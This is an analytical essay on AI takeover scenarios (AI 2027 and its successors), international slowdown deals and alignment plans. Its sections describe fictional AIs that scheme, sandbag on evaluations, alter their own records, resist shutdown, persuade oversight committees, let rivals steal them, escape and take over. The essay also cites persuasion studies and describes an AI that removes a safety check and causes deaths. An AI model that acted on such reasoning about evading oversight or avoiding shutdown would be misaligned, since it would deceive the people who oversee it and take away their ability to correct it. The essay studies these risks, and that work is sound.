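Even a deal that works at first would have to survive for eleven years. The chance that it lasts depends on how likely it is to collapse in any one year:

- At 1% a year, it has a 90% chance of lasting until 2040.
- At 5% a year, it has a 57% chance.
- At 10% a year, it has a 31% chance.

The risk would probably vary from year to year, because American voters would choose a president in 2032 and 2036, and a new president could withdraw from the deal. In *Intelligence Rising*, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and existing agreements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw that players disagreed widely about how such a president would behave, so this result reflects the players' assumptions as much as politics. Still, a deal that depends on one unusually far-sighted government is vulnerable at every election.

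Some readers think the plan assumes that the agreement will eventually break down and the race will resume. If they are right, a delay is worthwhile only if safety research advances faster than AI capability during it. A deal that collapsed after five years could still help a lot if researchers had learned how to check an AI's goals by then. It would help much less if they had spent those years waiting, or if both countries had built up so much computing power that the race resumed at a faster pace.

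The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four alternatives, called B, C, D and S, which cover the main ways the United States might respond, including not responding. It does not expect Plan A to happen. Timewell, a Japanese company, reports that the authors give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance and consider Plan D the most likely, at 25% to 50%. They do, however, treat the events that follow from the deal as predictions.

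In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander explains that the United States in the scenario makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they normally would and try to thwart American plans when that benefits them. Kokotajlo told Alexander that the plan should serve as a minimum standard. When politicians propose something else, people can ask whether they have a vision of where it leads, and whether it is at least as good. The scenario is therefore useful for comparing policies, but it doesn't address what to do when leaders have already made several bad decisions, which is the situation the committee in AI 2027 faces.

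### The case against Plan A

The most common complaint is that Plan A solves the technical problem of checking a deal better than the political problem of getting one. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, accepts that both countries could reasonably fear an uncontrolled AI, but argues that they would still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits, who inspects buildings with military uses and who gets the profits. The plan makes the deal attractive to China by giving Chinese companies American algorithms and time to catch up, which Friedman says are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. China, however, would see a deal that kept the Americans ahead as a way to hold it back.

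Whether Friedman is right depends mostly on how dangerous American leaders think the race is. In the earlier calculation, a government that puts the risk of takeover at 40% can give up more than a third of the future and still be better off, so sharing algorithms would be a small sacrifice, while a government that puts the risk at zero would refuse to share anything important. Friedman's objection is very strong in 2026 but would be weaker after clear evidence of adversarial misalignment. By then, though, there might not be time to install the devices, because preparing for an agreement takes years and governments are most likely to want one in the last few months.

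*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a second critic's reply to the AI Futures Project, argues that the plan is only half a deal because it details how governments would monitor every chip but has no real procedure for making decisions once they can. Suppose a company wants to train a more capable model, and American inspectors think it is safe but Chinese inspectors do not. If the model needs both countries' approval, either can stop all progress, perhaps for commercial reasons, but if it needs only one country's approval, the deal restrains nobody. A majority of the ten-member Oversight Committee in AI 2027 could outvote the rest, whereas two countries with one vote each would tie whenever they disagreed.

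The same critic welcomes the plan's transparency and thinks the public cannot judge AI companies without knowing how they train their models. This part of the plan does not need China's consent. The United States could require its own companies to publish more about their safety methods, although also publishing the algorithms would reduce its lead.

The plan also depends on the United States taking the initiative, as it did in the tabletop game that the humans won. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the deal as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions. The second game suggests that China would struggle to get such a ban alone if the Americans didn't want one. The AI Futures Project has been trying to change American minds. Timewell reports that the project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026 and a one-page summary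 of its policies in September, and that Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

### Proposals for slowing together in 2026

In 2026 there was some political support for a coordinated slowdown, but much more for preparing to slow down than for doing it. For example, the AI company employees who signed the July statement asked for tools that would make a joint slowdown possible, not for an immediate pause. The failed talks in AI 2027 point to a similar need, since those tools have to exist before an agreement can rely on them.

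In November, Dario Amodei proposed a law for the leading American developers. It would require the waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, as well as risk assessments and outside testing. It would also place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Large companies can afford inspectors and delays more easily than small ones. The objection is therefore a good reason to look closely at who would have to comply, but it is not evidence about whether the models are dangerous.

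A law would also address the antitrust risk of a joint pause, which the companies cannot easily resolve among themselves. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Whatever the courts decide, a company's lawyers are likely to worry much less about a joint pause that the government orders than about one that its executives arrange in a few days.

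None of this would bind China. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. In AI 2027's race ending, three months pass between the first signs that Agent-4 is misaligned and the arrival of superintelligence. Negotiations that began at those first signs and took a year would end about nine months after superintelligence arrived.

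## What the misaligned AI does while people decide

The people in AI 2027 have time to write a memo, set up a committee and vote because Agent-4 does nothing drastic to stop them. It runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and thinks far faster than the people investigating it, yet it carries on with its assigned work while they argue. If it resisted, they could lose the chance to respond before the committee first met.

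### Why Agent-4 stays put

Kokotajlo and colleagues give Agent-4 a simple reason to wait. As long as it seems trustworthy, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of Agent-5, so it can get what it wants by doing the job it already has. If it escaped from the data centre, somebody would eventually notice, and it would lose that position. They think an escape is possible but not the most likely course. In a footnote, they list three reasons why they could be wrong:

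- Agent-4 might find it hard to make a successor loyal to itself, in which case staying is worth less.
- Getting caught might not cost it much. With a rival close behind, OpenBrain might hastily retrain the copies it still had and put them back to work.
- Copies outside the data centre could move quickly and aggressively, because they would no longer need human approval.

Whether Agent-4 tries to escape depends on how likely OpenBrain is to shut it down. Suppose that escaping would give it a 20% chance of reaching its goals, and that staying works unless OpenBrain shuts it down. Before the memo, the risk of a shutdown might be 10%, so staying succeeds 90% of the time. If the committee is evenly divided, staying still succeeds about half the time. But once the committee has voted for a shutdown, staying has almost no chance of working, and escaping becomes the better option. An AI that reasons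 this way behaves well throughout the debate and resists only if it loses, much as the AI that Adler played might have done.

Good behaviour during the debate is weak evidence that an AI will accept the result. If it expected to lose, it would have a reason to prepare its escape before the vote, since the restrictions that followed might make escape impossible.

In the story, Agent-4 expects researchers to test it by adding noise, so it deliberately does worse on a few unrelated tasks that it thinks they will use for comparison. It picks the wrong tasks, which is partly why Agent-3 notices anything.

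### How people lose control in the race ending

After the vote to continue, Agent-4 becomes more careful, to avoid proving the safety team right. Its main task is to work out how to make Agent-5 loyal to it. OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers on the project, helped by copies of Agent-3 whose judgment they can't trust, while Agent-4 has 300,000 copies of itself. Agent-4 does most of its work openly, because the research needed to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 is very similar to that needed to make it loyal to OpenBrain. Agent-4 gives its successor the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

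Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4. OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more for either of these less capable models to monitor it, so the badly outclassed Agent-2 does most of the monitoring.

By December 2027, powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most do so for hours a day. It gives better advice than any human employee, but it slants that advice in its own favour and arranges deals between politicians to advance its plans. Officials who refuse to use it fall behind colleagues who do. A few people warn that it is gathering power, but their evidence is circumstantial, and the public remembers earlier warnings about AI disasters that never happened.

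Agent-5 could probably attempt a coup at this point, but people might still switch it off. It cares more about succeeding than about succeeding soon, so it mostly follows the rules and waits. Kokotajlo and colleagues say December was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Almost nobody notices, with the economy booming and politics friendlier than before.

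In 2028, officials still have to approve major decisions, but they almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. It warns the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI gives Beijing the same warning about the United States. Both countries hand more of their armed forces to AI. In 2029, the two AIs propose a peace agreement under which a single new AI will replace them both. The new AI serves the AIs that designed it, though people believe it will serve both countries. People trust the new AI more with each week that passes without a sign of treachery, until it kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

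Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that writing this part was like trying to predict the moves of a much better chess player. The details are guesses, but the general pattern depends on fewer assumptions. If an AI gains more by waiting than by attacking, people may not get a second warning after they dismiss the first.

### Whether Agent-4 would let the committee decide

One reader of AI 2027 asked why Agent-4 lets OpenBrain lock its shared memory in the slowdown ending. Agent-4 knows the methods for detecting misalignment and watches the company's network, so it should realise it has been caught and act before the committee does.

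The team had considered this objection and kept the story as it was. Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but not good enough at office politics to get the result it wants. The committee might also decide out of Agent-4's sight and lock the memory before it could react. An earlier escape attempt would have been very risky. And if Agent-4 could talk its way out of trouble, events would follow the race ending, so the objection is a reason to think the slowdown ending less likely.

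The reader replied that doing nothing was also risky, and suggested three less drastic options. Agent-4 could prepare a way to return after a shutdown. It could let a rival steal it and deny having helped. Or it could influence the people involved, for example by leaking embarrassing facts about staff who wanted to slow down, or by giving better advice to those who wanted to continue. The reader also doubted that OpenBrain could plan, write and test the memory lock without alerting the AI that guarded its network.

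The team called this the best objection it had received so far. It answered that none of this had happened in its games, though perhaps the players had lacked imagination. It thought the first two options were probably riskier for Agent-4 than the third, and that the third again made the slowdown ending less likely.

The games are weak evidence that Agent-4 would show restraint, since they include only the options that human players think of. The objection matters mainly for the hopeful ending, in which people restrict Agent-4, question its copies and shut it down without a fight. It matters little for the race ending, since Agent-4 gets its way there without resisting. Kokotajlo later conceded the point about the hopeful ending in a comment published by the AI Futures Project, calling it a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

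A real company could make the hopeful version more likely by planning any shutdown on systems the suspected AI does not run, and by setting up those systems before the company suspects any AI.

### Whether an AI could talk its way out

Influencing the committee is probably the safest of the reader's three options for Agent-4, and it is the only one researchers have tested on large numbers of people. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the race ending would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, since it argues for a conclusion that many important people already believe. They don't assume that a superintelligence could convince anybody of anything.

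Current AIs are already more persuasive than human experts in at least one setting, text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI moved opinions by about 13 points and the debaters by about 8. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

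The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and its replies were more than five times as long as the debaters' and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited its replies to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

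Covert persuasion works much less well than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some people's chatbots began to argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this shifted support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

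These figures can be applied to the Oversight Committee as a rough illustration. Suppose again that slowing down requires six of ten votes, and that each member independently has a 50% chance of voting for it. If Agent-4 reduced every member's chance by the amounts in the study, the result would change as follows:

| How Agent-4 argues for itself | Each member's chance of voting to slow down | Chance that the committee slows down |
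|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 50% | 38% |
| Covertly, for eight weeks | 49% | 35% |
| Openly, in one conversation with each member | 29% | 4% |

In the table, open persuasion would nearly settle the vote, but its real effect would probably be smaller. Velez and colleagues chose an issue few people have firm views on, and nobody in the conversation argued the other side. Committee members would also hear from the safety team, and they would know that Agent-4 was arguing for its own survival.

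The covert figure could be too low for a committee, because the chatbot in the experiment rarely found an opening. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw the subject come up. Officials who used an AI to think about AI policy would give it far more openings. But even the people who received the covert arguments moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, which would matter a great deal for an AI already under suspicion.

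Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 13 points to 2. But Agent-4 needs to sway the committee only until it votes, and Agent-5 talks to officials every day, so neither needs the effect of a single conversation to last.

The experiments suggest an easy precaution. A committee could refuse to talk to the AI directly and accept only a short written statement, with time to check each claim. That would remove the AI's advantage of speed and volume, but it would not help with Agent-5's other methods, which are producing false evidence about its own safety and making itself useful to officials over months. Neither study tested what happens when the persuader also controls the evidence, or when its audience depends on it for other work.

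### An AI that lets a rival steal it

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) centers on the second of the reader's options. It keeps AI 2027's dates but makes two main changes. OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

The closer race brings powerful AI to the public sooner. In mid-2027, a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's AI to update its medication software. The AI removes a safety check to make the software faster, knowing this could cause overdoses, and four patients die. Congress and the White House tighten oversight, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%. So the public and the government are already alarmed when the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October.

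By then, Agent-4 has planned for the possibility that OpenBrain might catch it. It regards an ordinary escape as a last resort, because it would have little computing power, no allies and no innocent explanation if somebody noticed. Instead, it lets Chinese hackers steal it. DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, agrees to work with the stolen copy, and DeepCent's research speeds up.

The American president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is trustworthy and concludes that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to anything odd in Elara-3's behaviour, so human experts find the results ambiguous. They still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president orders it shut down.

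This is a better decision than the committee makes in the race ending, but it comes too late. The United States has fallen behind China, and copies of Agent-4 have escaped from DeepCent. Agent-4 makes itself freely available and tells dozens of governments that the Americans shut it down because it refused to help them dominate the world. More than a dozen countries start using it, and it gains influence over some of their weapons.

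The AI under suspicion has therefore given away OpenBrain's lead before anyone could decide how much of it to sacrifice for caution. A committee that believed it had a two-month lead might have none left.

The crisis peaks in December, when Iran attacks an American company's data centre with drones and Russia and China threaten nuclear war. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and expect it to fall as Elara-3 improves, so they offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. The Americans accept, though they would probably have won a war. A public treaty then requires countries to switch off about 90% of the world's AI chips for several months, until they can install better ways to verify compliance.

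Kokotajlo found this sequence of events a little too fast and too optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the team's games. The outcome also depends on one company having succeeded at alignment. The scenario's author is more hopeful about this than the rest of the team and assumed alignment was slightly easier than in AI 2027.

Having more companies makes both such a success and a dangerous failure more likely. If three companies each had an independent 30% chance of building a trustworthy AI, there would be a 66% chance that at least one succeeded and a 97% chance that at least one failed. The outcome would then depend on which kind of AI had the advantage. A trustworthy AI can tell the truth about itself and may have most people's support and the use of their computers, while a misaligned one can break laws, cause harm and act without permission.

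### A worldwide shutdown that came too late

David Krueger, who has argued about the risks of AI for more than 12 years, took part in a Washington exercise based on AI 2027 with well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. In the game, the AI went rogue so openly that nobody could doubt it, and governments around the world agreed to unplug the servers. Neither ending of AI 2027 includes a response that strong in October.

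The shutdown took a few months. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a small number of computers, and most players concluded at the end that they had lost. They expected the AI to rebuild its power somehow, perhaps by deceiving people or by a method none of them would think of.

The players did not play out what happened next, so the defeat was their judgment, not a result of the game. A hidden AI with few chips would work slowly and could not do much research, which is why Agent-4 treats ordinary escape as a last resort in the other scenario. But the players had good reason to worry about even a few copies. Krueger argues that people can't stop an escaped AI from improving itself or taking over unless they can find or contain every copy. If investigators had an independent 90% chance of finding each of ten hidden copies, they would find all ten only about 35% of the time.

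Investigators would also need to know whether a copy of the AI had escaped. After an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment, Krueger argued that OpenAI should have to show, with very high confidence, that the model's weights had not left the company's servers. Krueger also asked whether the model could have altered the company's records, and whether OpenAI had relied too much on other AIs to investigate. These questions are sensible for any company that uses AI to guard its own systems, but they are not evidence that a copy escaped.

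Once the AI has escaped, switching off the company's servers stops only the copies that people know about, even if the vote to do so is unanimous. In the Washington game, the months that governments spent on the shutdown mattered more than any doubts about the evidence.

The players in Washington had also switched off every AI that might have helped them fight the hidden one. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the Americans keep Elara-3 running, and it recovers their lead and negotiates for them. This works only because Elara-3 is trustworthy. If it had been misaligned too, people would have had a second enemy, which might have cooperated with the first. The players avoided that risk by shutting everything down, but they then acted as if they had plenty of time when they set out to build AIs they could understand and control.

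## What the time gained by slowing is used for

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain has about six months to build an AI that people can trust. The committee votes to slow down in October 2027, the company is racing again by February 2028, and superintelligence arrives in April, only about four months later than in the race ending.

### Four replacements for Agent-4

Outside specialists help to question isolated copies of Agent-4, giving OpenBrain five times the expertise of its own ten or so alignment researchers. They come from different schools of thought, which helps in a field with no settled methods. The larger team can pursue dozens of ideas at once, whereas ten people who share a favourite theory may follow it for months before anyone objects.

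The idea that gets the most resources is to make the AI think in English. For the first replacement, Safer-1, Kokotajlo and colleagues have OpenBrain go back to the early, general stage of Agent-2's training and remove the "neuralese", the unreadable internal signals that later models think in, so that the AI has to write its reasoning down. The team also takes some precautions:

- It does not train the AI to make its written thoughts look good.
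- Software rewords the thoughts, which makes it hard for the AI to hide a code in its choice of words.
- On large tasks, one copy of the AI makes the plan, another explains it and another carries it out.

Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training rewards deception much as Agent-4's did. But people can generally tell what it is thinking, so they would soon notice a serious plot. Its successors follow quickly:

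| Model | Date | Research multiplier | Who can follow its reasoning | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | October 2027 | 70 | Nobody | No |
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20 | People | No |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | about 70 | People | Yes |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 | Safer-2 | As far as the team can tell |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | not given | Safer-3 | As far as the team can tell |

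According to a footnote, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because AI research now moves too fast for people to manage alone, and because the team thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. So Agent-4 helps build its own replacement in the same month that the company shuts it down for lying about its research. If Agent-4 had tampered with the tools for checking Safer-1's reasoning, the team might have trusted a false account of that reasoning. The story does not explore this possibility. A real company could lower the risk by having outsiders rebuild those tools with an older model.

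### Reading the reasoning and changing the training

Safer-1's main use is as a test subject. OpenBrain has a document called the Spec, which sets out the goals and principles that its AIs are supposed to have. The team then works in a loop:

1. It trains a version of the model in a particular way.
2. It reads the model's reasoning as the model works, and notes where the model's goals differ from the Spec.
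3. It changes the training to remove the cause.
4. It trains another version and compares again.

Suppose a version of the model reports a failed experiment as a success. If its reasoning shows that it misread the data, it needs to get better at statistics. If its reasoning shows that it expected the grader not to notice, the training is rewarding deception, and the team can fix the grader. The false report would look the same in both cases, so the team could not work out what to change from a test score alone.

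OpenBrain trains many misaligned models in this way before it reaches Safer-2. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a late 2025 critique on the forum LessWrong, quotes one of the scenario's suggested changes, spending perhaps 40% of the computing budget on alignment training instead of 1%.

In 2025, Anthropic's alignment blog proposed a similar process, in which researchers audit a model several times during training, using many methods in parallel. If they find signs of misalignment, they quickly identify the approximate cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary and try again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks so hard.

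Trying again until a model passes has a drawback. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit catches 90% of misaligned models and never rejects an aligned one.

| Chance that each attempt produces an aligned model | Average attempts before one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 47% |

The audit is equally good in both rows, but when alignment is hard, nearly half of the models that pass are misaligned. A company that passes on its sixth attempt should be more worried than one that passes on its second, unless it understood each failure and fixed the cause. Helping a company understand its failures is the main advantage of readable reasoning over a test that returns only a pass or a fail.

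For Safer-3, OpenBrain returns to a more powerful design, similar to Agent-4's. People can no longer follow the AI's thoughts, but Safer-2 can, and the team trusts Safer-2. Safer-3 then helps to design and check Safer-4, and so on without end. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving the right goals, the chance that the AI still had them would be about 90% after two handovers and about 60% after ten. The chain would be more reliable if each AI were a better inspector than the last, and less reliable if an early mistake made the later inspectors overlook the same flaw.

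### What has to go right

The loop works only if the written reasoning reflects what the AI is doing. In the accident at Google, a misplaced penalty taught a model to leave many of its shortcuts out of its written reasoning. OpenBrain would have to avoid every such accident while training many models in a hurry.

A readable AI also has to be good enough at research to be worth using. The author of the LessWrong critique doubted that an AI with today's kind of written reasoning could be, and argued from the length of tasks that models can complete:

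- A superhuman coder would have to manage tasks that take people about 800 hours.
- The later stages of training make a model's tasks at most about 20 times longer, so it would have to manage 40-hour tasks before those stages began.
- By the author's central estimate, that would take roughly 5,000 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training text. All the posts on Facebook probably contain about 140 trillion.

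If so, the first superhuman coders would use either neuralese or a new design whose reasoning people could still follow. If they used neuralese, OpenBrain would also have to invent a readable design for Safer-1 and Safer-2. Part of this argument is out of date. It relied on signs that progress had slowed in mid-2025, but METR found in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. The worry does not depend on those figures. If unreadable designs turn out to be much more capable, a company that insists on readable reasoning will give up more than the fall from 70 to 20 in the story.

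Alignment also has to be solvable with a few months of work. Two months at Safer-1's speed amount to a little over three years of ordinary algorithmic progress, and Safer-2 arrives soon afterwards. Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, wrote in December 2026 that the AI Futures Project does not think people are just a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up safety research. OpenBrain succeeds much faster than that view would suggest.

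Finally, people have to be able to trust the AIs' work. AIs do all the coding and most of the thinking on the project, which Kokotajlo and colleagues say would take hundreds of top human researchers many years without AI. People read the experiment reports, argue about them and decide what is safe. In February 2028, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 each think 75 times as fast as a person, so together they do as much thinking as 30 million people. If OpenBrain had 300 human alignment researchers, each would have to oversee the equivalent of 100,000 people. They could read only summaries and samples, so they would depend on other AIs to choose what they saw.

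### One chance with Safer-4

The president chooses to race in February, although Safer-3 has already laid out a deal with China as an alternative. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that even Safer-3 is not certain people would keep control of its successors, and thinks it could reduce the danger if it had more freedom to proceed cautiously. Racing gives Safer-3 the least time of the available options, even though the leaders have spent months building an AI whose advice they can trust.

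By April, the researchers can no longer keep up. OpenBrain has a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for Safer-4, and its tests suggest that the company would detect adversarial misalignment. But AIs wrote most of the safety case and the tests. Some of the team beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

The team knows it has only one chance with Safer-4, because if the model is misaligned, they will find out too late. When Safer-1 turned out to be misaligned, people could still read its thoughts, learn from them and train another model.

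At this stage, the two endings would look much alike to an outsider, because in both a superintelligence has passed reassuring tests that AIs largely wrote. The reason to trust Safer-4 more than Agent-5 is that the AIs that vouch for Safer-4 descend from one whose reasoning people could check for themselves, while Agent-5 was designed by an AI that was already deceiving its makers.

OpenBrain uses some of the time it gains to protect people from whoever controls the AI. Better alignment could make this danger worse, because an aligned AI still has to take orders from somebody. In November, some of the project's leaders fantasise about taking over the world by making the AIs secretly loyal to them. Readable reasoning makes this harder, because it lets researchers spot hidden loyalties as well as hidden goals. All members of the Oversight Committee must approve any change to the Spec, and every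 member can see the records of everyone's conversations with the AIs, except those of ordinary consumers. Even so, Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it plausible that the committee would later keep its power for good.

### DeepCent's quick fix

DeepCent wants an alignment method that barely slows it down, and tests that would show if the method had failed. OpenBrain gave up its lead for a design that was easier to check, but DeepCent keeps its design and hopes that its existing checks, perhaps behavioural tests and simple lie detectors, are good enough.

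A government that wants to continue AI development can always find a method that some expert supports, because hundreds of people on each side of the Pacific claim to have one. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that for years it has been easy to find at least one expert who will call almost anything safe, especially the expert's own idea. Officials have no accepted standard by which to overrule these experts.

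The method fails, and the next model, DeepCent-2, later betrays the Chinese government. Two more months on the same method and tests might not have made DeepCent any safer, since it would still have had no way to see what was wrong. The extra time helps OpenBrain because OpenBrain uses it to build a model it can learn from.

### Whether the ending needs a miracle

The MIRI commentary calls the slowdown ending an exercise in hope that depends on a large number of wildly lucky breaks, though it accepts that the ending is not meant to be realistic. The steps above support this criticism, since the reasoning has to stay honest, the alignment work has to succeed within months, and Safer-4 has to be built correctly on the first attempt.

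Kokotajlo and colleagues largely agree. They describe the ending as their best guess at how people could "successfully muddle through", with the help of luck, rude awakenings, changes of course, intense technical work and good people winning power struggles. They say they would not aim for it. That is a fair reply to anyone who reads the ending as a recommendation, but it does not make the ending more likely.

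They also point out that many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it, and they invite the companies to sketch their own plans in a ten-page scenario. If the companies are relying on AIs to align better AIs during a race, MIRI's objection applies more to them than to the story. A written plan would at least show which of OpenBrain's lucky breaks the companies were counting on.

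### How much safety a lead can buy

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, considered the value of extra time more generally in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Each plan suits a different level of willingness to slow down:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | about 10 years |
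| B | The American government, which treats a longer lead as a top security priority | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, which spends much of its lead on safety | a lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | Perhaps 10 to 30 people inside a company that is mostly unconcerned | almost none, and about 3% of the company's computing power |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at somewhat under half in Plan D's circumstances, about a fifth in Plan C's and under a tenth in Plan A's. On these estimates, a company reduces the risk more by using the first few months well than the world does by using the following decade. These are one person's judgments, and the circumstances differ in more than time. A company willing to use its lead for safety is probably more careful in other ways too, so the extra months probably don't explain the whole drop in risk.

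The estimates also fit Lifland's view that making the risk very small would take many years. A few months might reduce the risk to one in five, which is a large improvement but still far from very small.

OpenBrain's situation is somewhere between Plans B and C. It has a two-month lead, which the government extends by force. But Greenblatt's estimates allow for the possibility that alignment turns out to be easy, and OpenBrain has already caught its best AI deceiving it, so its risk is probably higher than the figure for a typical company with the same amount of time.

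A company with only a few months also has to choose when to use them. If it pauses early, its AIs are easier to control but less helpful for the research. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of the technical plan behind AI 2040, considers this choice for a leading company in Plan C. The company accepts some risk of losing control early on to save more time for making sure that people can safely hand the work over to AIs. The summary acknowledges that this probably carries a substantial risk of a takeover if the methods for controlling AIs stop working before the handover. OpenBrain does roughly the reverse. It retreats to a weaker AI, Safer-1, does its most careful work there and then rushes the final handover.

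Safety research needs computing power as well as time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its chips between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the main version, the company shifts chips from serving customers to safety research early on, so more capable AI arrives on the same dates as before. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting risk.

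The extra research roughly halves the total hazard in both cases, though the first improvement looks much bigger. The total hazard is −ln(1 − p), where p is the chance of catastrophe. It falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

When Gan kept the same limit on what customers lose but also cut capability research, the best rule tested did less than one percentage point better. This suggests that a company could become much safer without giving up any of its lead. However, the result depends on how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured. If progress depends mostly on a few hundred people having time to read and argue, as it does at OpenBrain, extra chips will help less and a delay will help more.

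### Six weeks at Anthropic

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its weights. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision, and he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

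The AI Futures Project estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure Lifland calls slightly too low. The estimate comes from a model of how AI progress speeds up as AIs do more of the research. The team can use the model to compare when AI reaches various milestones with and without a given measure.

During the delay, Anthropic's staff and existing AIs keep finding better methods, which the postponed model will benefit from when its training starts. The company mainly loses the extra help the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime. As a rough illustration, if that model would have sped up progress by 6%, a six-week delay would lose Anthropic 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. Stopping all research for the same period would lose it the full six weeks.

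A pause at one company can also delay dangerous AI by less than the length of the pause. Suppose one company would build a dangerous AI on 1 June and its rival would build one on 1 July. If the first company alone stops all work for six weeks, the world gains only a month, because the rival gets there first. If both would have built it on the same day, the world gains nothing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post used this kind of reasoning to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop completely on its own. The reader supposed that things had about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic went fast and 60% if a rival did. On those numbers, a pause that raised Anthropic's own chance to 90% would be worthwhile only if it carried less than a one-in-three chance of losing the race.

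The six weeks still give Anthropic time to improve its security before there are new weights to steal, even if the delay does little to change when dangerous AI arrives elsewhere. In September, Amodei wrote of slowing down that "we must make wise use of the time we gain", and improving security is a sensible use.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. Another reader asked whether the company might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. Such an audit could answer the reader's question.

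Larsen and Dean would then limit the share of computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19%. The share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%, and the share for customers from 19% to 51%. Gan's main version does nearly the opposite, taking the computing power for safety research from customers and leaving capability research untouched.

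They estimate that a limit of 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. That is more than a hundred times the estimated effect of Anthropic's six weeks, because the limit would slow the research itself, month after month, and would also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

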